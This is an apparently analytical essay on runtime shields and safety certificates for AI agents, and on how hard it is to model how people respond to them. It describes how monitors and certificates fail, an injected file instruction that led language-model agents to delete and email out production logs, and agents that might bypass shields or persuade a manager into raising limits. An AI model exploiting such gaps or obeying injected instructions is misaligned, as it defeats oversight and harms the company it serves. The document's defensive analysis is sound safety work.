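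Ray's theorem is that a shield can enforce a rule if and only if every violation shows up after finitely many actions and the shield can recognise, from the history so far, which next action would complete one. The shield then blocks that action. The first condition is necessary because an agent could otherwise break a rule through an endless sequence of actions without the violation ever becoming certain. At every step the agent might still go on to comply, so the shield would have to allow the next action and would end up allowing the whole sequence.

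For example, a company might require the assistant to confirm every payment by email but set no deadline. An assistant that hasn't confirmed a payment could still do so later, so no finite history proves a violation. The shield can't block the payment either, because the assistant might have gone on to confirm it. The company could instead require the confirmation to be the assistant's next action after the payment. A shield can enforce this by blocking every other action until the confirmation is sent, although it can't make the assistant send it.

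The office assistant's transfer cap passes Ray's test. The shield keeps a running total, so if the assistant has already sent £4,800 today and proposes another £300, the shield blocks the transfer. The shield also needs a clock that the assistant can't change. A ban on deleting listed files also passes, as does a rule that the assistant sends nothing after its user revokes access. An assessor can test the cap by proposing transfers just below and just above the remaining allowance, and again on either side of midnight. The shield fails if it allows an excessive transfer or blocks a permitted one.

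Ray also proves that no program can always work out before use whether a set of rules would ever block anything, if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether a counter is zero. Ray shows that this check is possible for a simpler class of rules, in which counters only go up and the shield compares them with fixed limits. That class includes an ordinary daily cap, but not one that lets refunds restore the allowance.

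The shield must also determine what an action does. A transfer call includes its amount, but a shell command may start a script whose effects aren't visible in the command's text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. The system records the command's requests to the operating system, translates them into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and makes the effects real only if a monitor written in Lean approves. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report file and issues the same upload command again. The monitor blocks the second upload because the file now has a "sensitive" label.

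The translation overapproximates, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the system assumes data moved between them. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, the system blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks through services it can't trace and harm that lies purely in the meaning of what the agent writes. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the translation is right.

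### Private data and fallible judges

The rule against sending private data to strangers fails Ray's test in practice. A single email can break it, but the shield has no exact way to recognise such an email. It relies on a judge, usually another language model, to score each email, and blocks those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer leaks through but blocks more harmless emails. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that no combination of judges can improve this trade-off beyond a limit set by the available information.

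The company can test the judge on known leaks and choose a threshold at which it misses few enough of them. This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees a limit on the average miss rate if future leaks resemble the known ones, even if the judge is poor. But sometimes the only threshold that qualifies blocks everything.

Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. At a target miss rate of 5%, the method blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used. The small sample is enough to explain this. Ray calibrated on half of the examples at a time, which gives at most 18 harmful ones, and the standard method adds one imaginary miss as a precaution. Even a judge that missed nothing would therefore have a limit of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% target. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78%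 of the harmless ones.

Long tasks need far more examples. If the assistant takes 200 actions a day and the company accepts a 5% daily risk of a leak, an equal split allows each action 0.025%. Meeting that target would take about 4,000 examples of leaks with no misses. Ray points out that the company can avoid dividing the risk by calibrating on whole tasks, if it has enough comparable ones.

Errors can also combine when several fallible tools handle the same data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the combined risk without assuming that errors are independent. In its example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outsider. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability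 0.1. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not, which raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The difference can be much larger. Running the same redaction tool twice appears to cut its failure rate from 10% to 1%, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again. The bound allows for this, but not for an attacker who can change the failure rates, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume cannot happen. If someone could write the sensitive parts of file A in a form that the tool always misses, the upper bound in the example would rise from 30% to 100%.

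### A model of the environment in a few facts

Even when a shield recognises every action correctly, an action's effect may be uncertain, because commands can fail to work as intended and other systems can respond unpredictably. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses ordinary logs to bound the chance that an agent behind a shield causes irreversible harm during a task.

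In their method, engineers first abstract the full transcript of prompts, tool calls and results into a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has permission to write" and "a destructive command has run". Each combination of answers is a state, and some states count as unsafe. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a human. The shield lists the permitted actions for each state and always includes HALT.

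The certificate rests on four assumptions about this model:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the office assistant | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov property | Given the current state and action, earlier events don't affect the odds of what happens next | The state doesn't record that the assistant copied salaries into a file it is about to send | Compare the results of the same action in the same state after different histories |
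| Irreversibility | An unsafe state stays unsafe | A restart clears the record that a destructive command ran | Trigger the record on a test system, then try every way of resetting it |
| Safe stop | The agent can halt at any time without causing harm | Halting halfway through a file transfer leaves both copies damaged | Halt test runs after each kind of action |
| Controller independence | The odds depend on the state and action, not on which model chose the action | Two models both call "delete", but one tends to pick more important files | Give both models the same tasks and compare the results of each action |

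Engineers can fix the last failure by splitting "delete" into separate actions for protected and unprotected files, or by recording in the state whether a file is protected. Any detail of a tool call that affects safety has to appear in either the action or the state.

### From logs to a certificate

For every pair of a state and an action, the engineers also list the states that could come next. Baheri and Wei call this list a candidate successor set. The engineers then use the logs to estimate the probability of each state in it. If an action led to state X in 3,000 of 4,000 uses, the estimated probability of X is 75%.

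An agent's choices depend on what has already happened, which can distort such estimates. For example, an agent that repeats a command until it succeeds leaves a log whose length depends on the results. To avoid this, Baheri and Wei fix a number of samples for each pair before looking at the data, use exactly that many, and discard the rest. If a pair has too few samples, they ignore its data and allow any probabilities over the listed states. Companies that already have logs can't fix the number before seeing them, so Baheri and Wei recommend other statistical methods for existing logs.

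The true probabilities will differ somewhat from the estimates. Baheri and Wei measure the gap by adding up the differences over all the listed states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every sufficiently sampled pair is at most

β = √[(2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R / δ)],

where n is the number of samples, k is the number of listed states for that pair, and R is the number of pairs whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose there are 4 listed states, 100 uncertain pairs and 4,000 samples, and δ is 0.05. Then (2^4 − 2) × 100 / 0.05 is 28,000, whose natural logarithm is about 10.24, and β is √(2 × 10.24 / 4,000), or about 0.072.

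Moving probability from one state to another changes both, so a gap of 0.072 allows a shift of at most 0.036. If an unsafe state is on an action's list but never followed the action in 4,000 uses, the calculation must still include a 3.6% chance that it will. In the worst case, an agent that could use the action ten times would have roughly a 30% chance of causing harm.

The next stage, robust value iteration, combines these single-step uncertainties over a whole task. Let V_k(s) be the highest possible chance of reaching an unsafe state within k more actions, starting from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In any other state, V_0 is 0 and

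V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities q within β of the estimates, of Σ q(s′) × V_(k−1)(s′).

The sum is over the listed next states s′. To find the worst q, the program shifts as much probability as β allows from the safest of these states to the most dangerous. Like reachability analysis for aircraft, the method works backwards and assumes the worst case for everything uncertain. Here that means both the agent's choices and whatever is still unknown about the environment.

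The theorem applies when the four assumptions hold and the lists are complete. In that case, with probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, every agent behind the shield has at most a V_T(s₀) chance of reaching an unsafe state within T actions from the starting state s₀. Because the bound covers every such agent, the company can replace the language model without recalculating the bound, provided the environment, the tools and their permissions stay the same.

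Baheri and Wei's bound covers every possible agent, so it also solves a problem that Ray identifies with logs from unshielded agents. Two agents can behave identically until a shield blocks a harmful action, after which one stops and the other tries a different harmful action. Logs from before the shield was installed can't distinguish the two agents, but the bound covers both.

The certificate contains two probabilities, δ and the certified risk, and both contribute to the overall chance of harm. If each is 5%, that chance could be almost 10%, because the logs might have been unrepresentative. In the example above, making δ a thousand times smaller raises β only from 0.072 to 0.093. Reducing the certified risk requires far more data. To limit an unseen but listed harm to one in a billion per action, this formula would require about 5 × 10^18 samples of that action. A different formula could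 require fewer, but without other knowledge any method would need on the order of a billion.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method where they knew the true probabilities. An agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with an unsafe 3 × 3 block in the middle, and each move goes wrong with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst possible agent almost always ends up in the unsafe block within 16 moves. A program used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10% to design a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, and an agent trying to cause harm succeeded in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes.

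They then repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sample sizes. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the budget every time. The drawback of this caution was that the first shield forbade about half of all state–action pairs. It would have forbidden about a quarter if the method could have used every sample instead of discarding some.

The file-system test is closer to an office assistant's work. The agent has to make an authorised change in a protected directory after obtaining confirmation. It can cause harm by changing permissions before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that did neither. Baheri and Wei built five kinds of shield from such logs, repeated the test with 200 random seeds, and let an adversary act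 behind each shield:

| Shield | Certified risk | Adversary's chance of causing harm | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian uncertainty estimates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
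| Baheri and Wei's method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield that treated the estimates as exact gave harmful outcomes a probability of zero because they had never appeared in the logs. It certified zero risk and failed on every seed. Baheri and Wei's method treats an untried action as if its worst listed outcome were certain, so it blocked the actions that could lead to harm. A competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks with each of the five shields.

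Baheri and Wei put seven agents behind a shield built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent itself, and the other six used small Qwen2.5 language models in different sizes and settings. Each agent ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of episodes in which an agent caused harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the agents. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes, so the average rate of harm is below about 0.29% with 95% confidence.

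The shield sometimes made an agent more useful. One mid-sized model tended to change permissions before getting the required confirmation. When the shield blocked the change and prompted the model again, it sought confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, kept proposing the forbidden change until the shield halted it, and never completed a task.

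These results confirm that the calculation works when the model of the environment is right. They provide little evidence that engineers could build such a model for a real office, because Baheri and Wei designed the sandbox and knew every route to harm when they chose which facts to record. A more capable agent might also look for a way to bypass the shield, and the certificate doesn't cover actions that do so.

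### The lists as a structural prior

The candidate successor sets are the structural prior in this method, because engineers write them from knowledge of the tools, not from the logs. In the file-system test, episodes stopped after ten calls, so the logs contained at most 40,000 calls. Every pair that met its sample requirement had at least 9,118 observations, so at most four of the 96 pairs can have met it. For the other pairs, at least 92, the calculation relied on the candidate sets alone.

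The certified risk of 0.00 must also come mainly from the lists. With 4,000 samples, a few per cent of doubt would remain about any harmful outcome listed for a permitted action, so the certified risk can be close to zero only if the lists contain almost no route from permitted actions to harm.

Omitting a possible outcome therefore voids the guarantee. Suppose the office assistant can email a staff mailing list, and the engineers list only two results, delivery and a bounce. If someone has added an outside contractor to the mailing list, an email could also send private data outside the company. The program calculates the certified risk as if this were impossible. If the engineers list only one result for an action, the program treats that result as certain and does not use the logs for that action. An assessor should examine these single-result entries first.

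Listing too many outcomes is always safe, so engineers can include every state when in doubt. Doing so roughly doubled β on the grid. But even a list of every state contains only combinations of the chosen facts. If none of those facts records whether private data has left the company, the model doesn't include that harm.

An assessor can test the lists by looking for logged outcomes they omit and by running each tool on a copy of the system with unusual inputs, full disks and expired permissions. A single unlisted outcome refutes a list, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. An assessor who wants stronger evidence needs the tool's source code or a proof about it. If someone left "erases the archive" off the list for the unfamiliar "consolidate" command without reading its code, the certificate would depend on a guess about what the command does.

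### Testing the Markov assumption

The Markov assumption requires the recorded facts to capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. It can fail in Sistla and colleagues' status report example, where the same upload command is harmless before the agent copies the inventory into the file and harmful afterwards. If no fact records the copying, the two situations look identical, and the logs will show only an average over the two.

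Baheri and Wei tested the assumption by checking whether the result of an action also depends on the previous state. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 pairs.

Passing the test can't confirm the assumption, because the test examines only pairs that occur often enough in the logs, and only one kind of history. It would probably miss an account that locks after ten failed logins spread over a week. When Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, no pair on the grid had enough data to test.

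They also calculate how much the certified risk rises under a weaker assumption. Let η be the largest difference that history can make to the probabilities for any pair, measured in the same way as β. The increase is then at most T × η / 2, where T is the number of actions. For a task of 10 actions with a risk budget of 0.05, η must stay below 0.01 to keep this bound within the budget, even if the certified risk was otherwise zero. For 200 actions, η must stay below 0.0005.

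The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the file-system test was 0.08, but chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.20 in a sample of that size. We therefore can't tell from this measurement whether η is 0.08, 0.01 or zero. If η were 0.08, the surcharge could be as high as 0.4, eight times the budget. Reducing the random error from 0.20 to 0.01 would take about 400 times as much data, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

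The surcharge formula gives the worst case. History can change only the probabilities of the listed outcomes, so there is no surcharge if no permitted action's list includes an outcome that can lead to harm. The guarantee then depends entirely on the lists being complete for every possible history.

Recording more facts makes the Markov assumption more plausible, but each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. With 10 facts and 20 types of action, there could be 20,480 state-action pairs, and 4,000 samples of each would require about 82 million logged actions. An assistant that takes 200 actions a day would need more than a thousand years to produce them. Many pairs would never occur or would have only one possible outcome, so the number needed could be much smaller. Even so, a company usually has to choose between a detailed model with little data for each pair and a simple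 one that leaves out relevant history.

### Markov models of the agent itself

Baheri and Wei model only how the environment responds. Several other groups fit a Markov model to the agent and its environment together, so they need new logs whenever the agent changes. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) did this in *SafetyDrift* with 357 runs of agents based on Claude Sonnet, assigning each step one of five risk levels from "safe" to "violated". A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption, but they kept the simple model because it was fast and because a version with a longer memory detected violations equally well.

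Their results show how much leaving out one fact, the kind of task, can distort an estimate of risk. Over all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps. The chance was 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. Their monitor therefore uses a separate model for each kind of task. It detected 36 of 38 violations in the test runs and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. It judged emails by what the agent had read earlier, not by their content, so some of those violations may have been harmless.

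A warning system can work well with a rough model, because its users can measure how many violations it catches. A certified probability is usually too low to check directly, so thorough testing of the model behind it matters more. Some tests are too weak to detect a wrong model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) generated 15 sets of artificial runs from a process with a longer memory than a Markov model allows. A test that looked only at how long successful runs took accepted the Markov model every time, while a direct comparison with a longer-memory model rejected it every time.

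Methods also differ in how they treat events the logs don't contain. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats unobserved transitions as impossible. That suits its aim of detecting unusual behaviour, but any failure probability calculated from such a model has the same weakness as the shield that certified zero risk and failed on every seed.

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) instead ask experts which transitions are possible and give each of those a small probability even if it never occurs in the logs. In tests with simulated household agents, this monitor cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agents still completed about 80% as many tasks as before. The experts' list is the same kind of prior as Baheri and Wei's successor sets. It has the same gap, since a transition missing from both the list and the logs gets a probability of zero.

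## Checking whether people's responses can be bounded

Baheri and Wei's certificate depends on a complete list of what could follow each action. For an email, that list includes whatever the reader might do next, which even engineers who know the company's tools thoroughly may be unable to predict. A car's controller also has to cope with other people, but tyres and brakes limit how fast another driver can change speed. A proof about how people respond to the office assistant would need a comparable limit on their responses.

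People's physical limits do little to bound their responses. A manager's typing speed is limited, but the one-word reply "yes" can authorise a payment of £10 or £10 million. A customer can read an email and cancel a ten-year contract within a minute. Share prices can change at any speed unless an exchange imposes a limit. A useful bound would have to limit how much people's behaviour changes for a given change in the agent's.

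### A sensitivity bound for a population

The most exact candidate comes from research on predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such reactions with a function D. If the bank deploys a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training sets), then D(θ) is the distribution of incomes, defaults and other data that results. The population is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

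W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × distance(θ, θ′).

W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The condition is a Lipschitz bound on a whole population.

Suppose a company forecasts how many days its customers will take to pay and prints the forecast on its invoices. If ε is 0.5, raising the forecast by 4 days can delay payment by at most 2 days on average. The company can rely on this limit without knowing why customers pay when they do, much as an engineer can rely on a car's maximum acceleration without knowing where the driver is going.

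However, the bound covers only averages. An average loss of 1p across a million customers could mean that everyone loses a penny, or that one customer loses £10,000. Even a correct ε therefore does little to rule out rare, serious harm to individuals.

The distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much a neural network has changed. It works for a formula with a few coefficients, but reordering a network's internal units can change billions of parameters without changing any output, and people react to outputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes versions of the condition that depend only on the model's behaviour. Applying these to emails again requires a validated measure of distance in meaning.

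### When retraining settles down

A company whose forecasts have become inaccurate usually retrains its model on recent data. The new model changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if deploying it and retraining on the resulting data produces the same model.

Their convergence theorem uses two properties of the loss, the function that scores prediction errors. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

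To see this with the invoices, suppose customers take 10 days on average when there is no forecast, and each day of forecast adds ε days. The company's loss is half the squared error, which *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also uses in its simulations. For this loss β and γ are both 1, so ε must be below 1. Each time the company retrains, the new forecast is the latest average:

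| ε | Successive forecasts (days) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, … | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4, … | Settles at 100 |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4, … | Grows without limit |

Retraining can converge to a bad result. When ε is 0.9, the forecasts eventually become accurate, but by then customers take 100 days to pay instead of 10. The result can also be bad by the company's own measure, expected loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which ε is below γ/β and retraining converges, but the only stable model has the highest expected loss of any model, with each model's loss measured after people have reacted to it.

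The condition on ε is less strict if the model causes only part of the change in the data. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share α of the data doesn't react to the model, the limit rises to γ/((1 − α)β). For instance, if half of the customers never read the forecast, retraining converges for any ε below 2. But those customers may change their habits for other reasons, and the stable forecast then changes too.

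If people's behaviour jumps, no value of ε is large enough to bound it. In a hypothetical town, everyone drives to work if the forecast says the roads will be less than half full, and everyone stays at home otherwise. Because a low forecast fills the roads and a high one empties them, a company that retrains its model each day will alternate between low and high forecasts for ever. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with the same mathematics to show that a stable model may not exist.

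*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing a mixture of models. It studies "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model on the same data. It proves that the models such a method produces form a stable mixture, however people respond. In the town, the method could end up issuing forecasts just above and just below one half, about equally often. No single forecast would have done better on the resulting data, but the roads would still switch between full and empty. The theorem needs no assumptions about people because it doesn't limit what they do, but a safety proof needs such a limit.

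The original convergence theorem doesn't cover retraining language models either. Perdomo and colleagues show that if γ is zero, retraining can fail to converge no matter how small ε is. A language model's loss has no positive minimum curvature across all parameter settings, so γ/β doesn't give a safe limit on ε for an assistant that learns from its own correspondence.

### Whether anyone has measured ε

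Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that deployed a series of models on a real population and recorded how the data changed. The reasons they give are that such an experiment could be very expensive or unethical, and that its results would cover only the models tried and apply to only one model design. Researchers usually assume a formula for people's reactions instead. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring uses real data on applicants, but the applicants react according to a rule in which the researchers set ε themselves.

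The closest thing to a measurement comes from web searches. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension moved the result down and also added advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%.

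A small change on a screen can therefore change behaviour a great deal. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues present their figures as a lower bound on the search engine's influence, since an arrangement they didn't try might have a larger effect. A proof needs an upper bound, which measurements alone can't supply for people or machines.

If a developer offers a value of ε, an assessor should ask which changes to the model the developer tried, on whom, and for how long. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adapt to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring system. A test that ends too early makes people look less sensitive than they are. One confirmed counterexample refutes the bound, as it would for a machine.

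### Why fitted regularities can break

Even a careful estimate of ε could fail once the company acts on it, for a reason economists call the Lucas critique. In the 1970s many economists predicted the effects of government policies with equations fitted to past data about whole economies. Some of these models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models' success at short-term forecasting was no evidence for such conclusions. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If the policy changes, people's expectations change, and so do the equations.

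Lucas also explained how a model could forecast well and still be useless for judging policies. Forecasters regularly refitted their equations, and when recent forecasts had all been too high or all too low, they adjusted the next one to compensate. These corrections keep short-term forecasts accurate while the underlying relationships drift, but nobody can make them for an untried policy.

Household spending was one of Lucas's examples. Suppose households spend 90% of what they regard as their long-run income, and every past change in income has been permanent. A model fitted to this history will predict that households spend 90p of each extra pound. If the government then pays each household a single bonus of £1,000, the model will predict that each spends £900 of it that year. But a household that knows the bonus won't be repeated might treat it as an extra £50 a year of long-run income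 (using a discount factor of 0.95), and so spend only £45. Households still decide how much to spend in the same way, but the new policy has changed how this year's income relates to long-run income.

The same thing could happen to the office assistant's employer. Suppose its records show that customers with overdue bills usually pay within a week if offered a 5% discount. If the assistant starts offering the discount to every late payer, customers have a reason to pay late. A proof that used the old records would underestimate the number of overdue bills, even if the records were accurate.

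*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that its method is open to Lucas's objection, but cites earlier work by Leeper, Sims and Zha arguing that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy. Until people notice, the old relationships may continue to hold. This makes it reasonable to trust old data during a trial in which the assistant handles 1% of the company's correspondence, but not during full deployment, when customers are much more likely to notice.

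Economists' main remedy is to model what lies behind people's decisions, such as their preferences and the available technology, assuming that these stay the same when policy changes. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested how much this can help. Machine-learning models trained on data from simulated economies predicted ordinary conditions well, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large under extreme shocks. Training the same kinds of model on simulated data for rare conditions and new policies roughly halved the more flexible models' errors under extreme shocks. It also reduced errors by a factor of 10 to 280 where a new policy had pushed the economy into unfamiliar conditions.

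Xu's experiment took both its extra data and its ground truth from simulated economies. It therefore shows how valuable the right structure would be, but it can't show that economists know that structure for a real economy. An assessor should ask which quantities a model holds fixed under the new policy, and whether they stayed fixed when a similar policy changed in the past.

### Predicting individuals and predicting groups

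If people were predictable enough, an assessor might accept a model of their behaviour without a law to support it. The Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020, tested how well people's outcomes could be predicted. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. Using thousands of facts about each family up to the time the child was nine, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5% in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

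Language models offer a newer approach, because they can answer questions in the role of a particular person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. On a standard social survey, the model matched each person's answers 85% as accurately as the person did when retaking the survey two weeks later.

In a broader and less encouraging test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to earlier surveys, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's response and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in responses. The twins' responses also varied less than the people's, which is a serious fault for safety because harm often comes from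 the few people who react unusually. More capable models may do better, but success on surveys would still not show how people behave when they have something to gain by acting in ways the model doesn't predict.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Wisconsin gives its schools a score for each pupil's risk of not finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of these scores in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk pupils. The scores separate the groups well, but predicting that a particular high-risk pupil would not graduate on time would be wrong 70% of the time. Using only information about schools and districts to choose pupils for extra help was about as effective as using the scores.

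The same study estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Even with data on more than 200,000 pupils, it could not settle whether the effect of this one label was positive, negative or zero. The Wisconsin data therefore don't establish that outcomes jump at the cutoff, although Farina and Perdomo cite them as an example of such a jump.

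Averaging makes a group more predictable only if people act fairly independently. Suppose a million homes each use 1 kilowatt of electricity on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If the homes vary independently, total demand is 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, or 0.1% of the total. Suppose instead that the demands of any two homes have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because many people watch the same football match. The standard deviation then rises to about 100 megawatts, or 10% of the total, and adding more homes will not reduce that percentage.

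An AI agent can create such a correlation. If a million households let the same assistant decide when to charge their cars, one software update could change all their decisions at once. Anyone assessing a forecast of group behaviour should therefore look at its errors on days when many people had the same reason to act. If those errors are much larger than the model's stated uncertainty allows, the model has underestimated how strongly people's actions are correlated.

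### The dispute over modelling social harm

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to several critics, including Andrew Dickson, who argues that nobody should expect a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform. In Dickson's view, whoever builds the world model can't know whether a reader will ignore the chatbot's answer, post it online or use it in a political speech, so it isn't clear whose minds the model should include. A true statement can also mislead when somebody repeats it out of context.

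Ammann largely agrees about chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and also considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people's actions in ways that don't average out. But Ammann defends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour.

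The two therefore disagree less than it may seem. Both would reject a promise to prove that the office assistant never misleads the recipient of an email. Ammann's case for grids is strong for the equipment, which obeys the laws of physics, and weaker for demand, because households' demand is correlated. Supply chains are harder still, because a chain may depend on so few firms that averaging doesn't help, and a shortage gives all of them a reason to hoard at once. When shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper in early 2020, each person's purchase gave others more reason to buy.

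Ammann suggests two safeguards for when a world model turns out to be wrong. A monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a more cautious backup system. The operator can also deploy the AI for a fixed period and shut it down at the end unless it passes verification again. Both safeguards depend on detecting people's reactions in time. A monitor might detect that an email has started a false rumour, but the backup system can't make people forget it. And if borrowers take two years to adapt to a lending model, many one-month deployments could pass verification before the problem appears.

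Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that world models must include people, because AI's unforeseen consequences affect the social world as much as the physical one. Worden wants the model to be conventional software that engineers can analyse, rather than another neural network.

This is a good argument that a guarantee is incomplete without a model of people, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an adequate one. By Worden's own standard, an engineering theory should be simple compared with the amount of data it explains. The models in the Fragile Families Challenge did badly by that standard because they used a great deal of data and explained very little. A model of social life would have to meet the same standard whether people or a language model wrote it.

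### Limits that institutions impose

Worden's example of a steam locomotive also suggests a more practical approach. The locomotive's safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because it runs on rails. Institutions can similarly restrict transactions to limit what any response can lead to, so they don't have to predict how people will respond.

Suppose the payment service enforces the assistant's cap of £5,000 a day, and an independent check finds any fraudulent payment within 72 hours and stops further transfers. Since 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days, a fraudster can take at most £20,000. This limit is calculated in the same way as the distance a car can travel during its driver's reaction time, which is at most the car's top speed multiplied by that time. The limit holds even if the fraudster completely deceives both the assistant and its manager, as long as neither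 can change the cap or the check.

Cooling-off periods limit harm by making decisions reversible. In the UK, for example, people can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. If an email from the assistant misleads a customer into buying something, the customer can undo the purchase, but only if they notice the problem and act on it. A holding period is more reliable if the payment service keeps the money until somebody has checked the transfer, because then the money isn't sent if nobody acts.

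| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily payment cap | Money that leaves through the capped service | Other accounts, and contracts that commit the company to pay later | List every way to spend or commit money, and try to exceed the cap through each |
| Holding period with a check | Losses from payments that the checker rejects | Convincing frauds that the checker approves | Insert fake payments and count how many the checker stops |
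| Approval by two people | Payments that one deceived person could authorise | A message that deceives both | Send both people the same plausible but false request |
| Daily limit on email recipients | The number of people the assistant can reach directly | Mailing lists and forwarded messages | Send a test email to a mailing list and see how the software counts it |

People may also change their behaviour in response to a limit, as the Lucas critique suggests. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. On the fourth day of trading under the rule, the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. The halts stopped trading as the rule required,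 but they did not calm investors as expected.

An assessor should therefore separate what a limit enforces from the effect its designers hope it will have on people. A test can confirm that a payment cap enforces a maximum. The claim that the cap will discourage fraudsters is a prediction about behaviour and needs the same evidence as any other behavioural prediction.

The assessor should also find out who can change the limit. If a manager can raise it alone, an assistant that writes persuasive emails might get it raised, and the guarantee would depend on how the manager responds to persuasion. The company can prevent this by requiring changes to go through people the assistant can't contact, and by having them take effect only after several days. The assessor can test this by requesting a change from the assistant's own account, which should fail.

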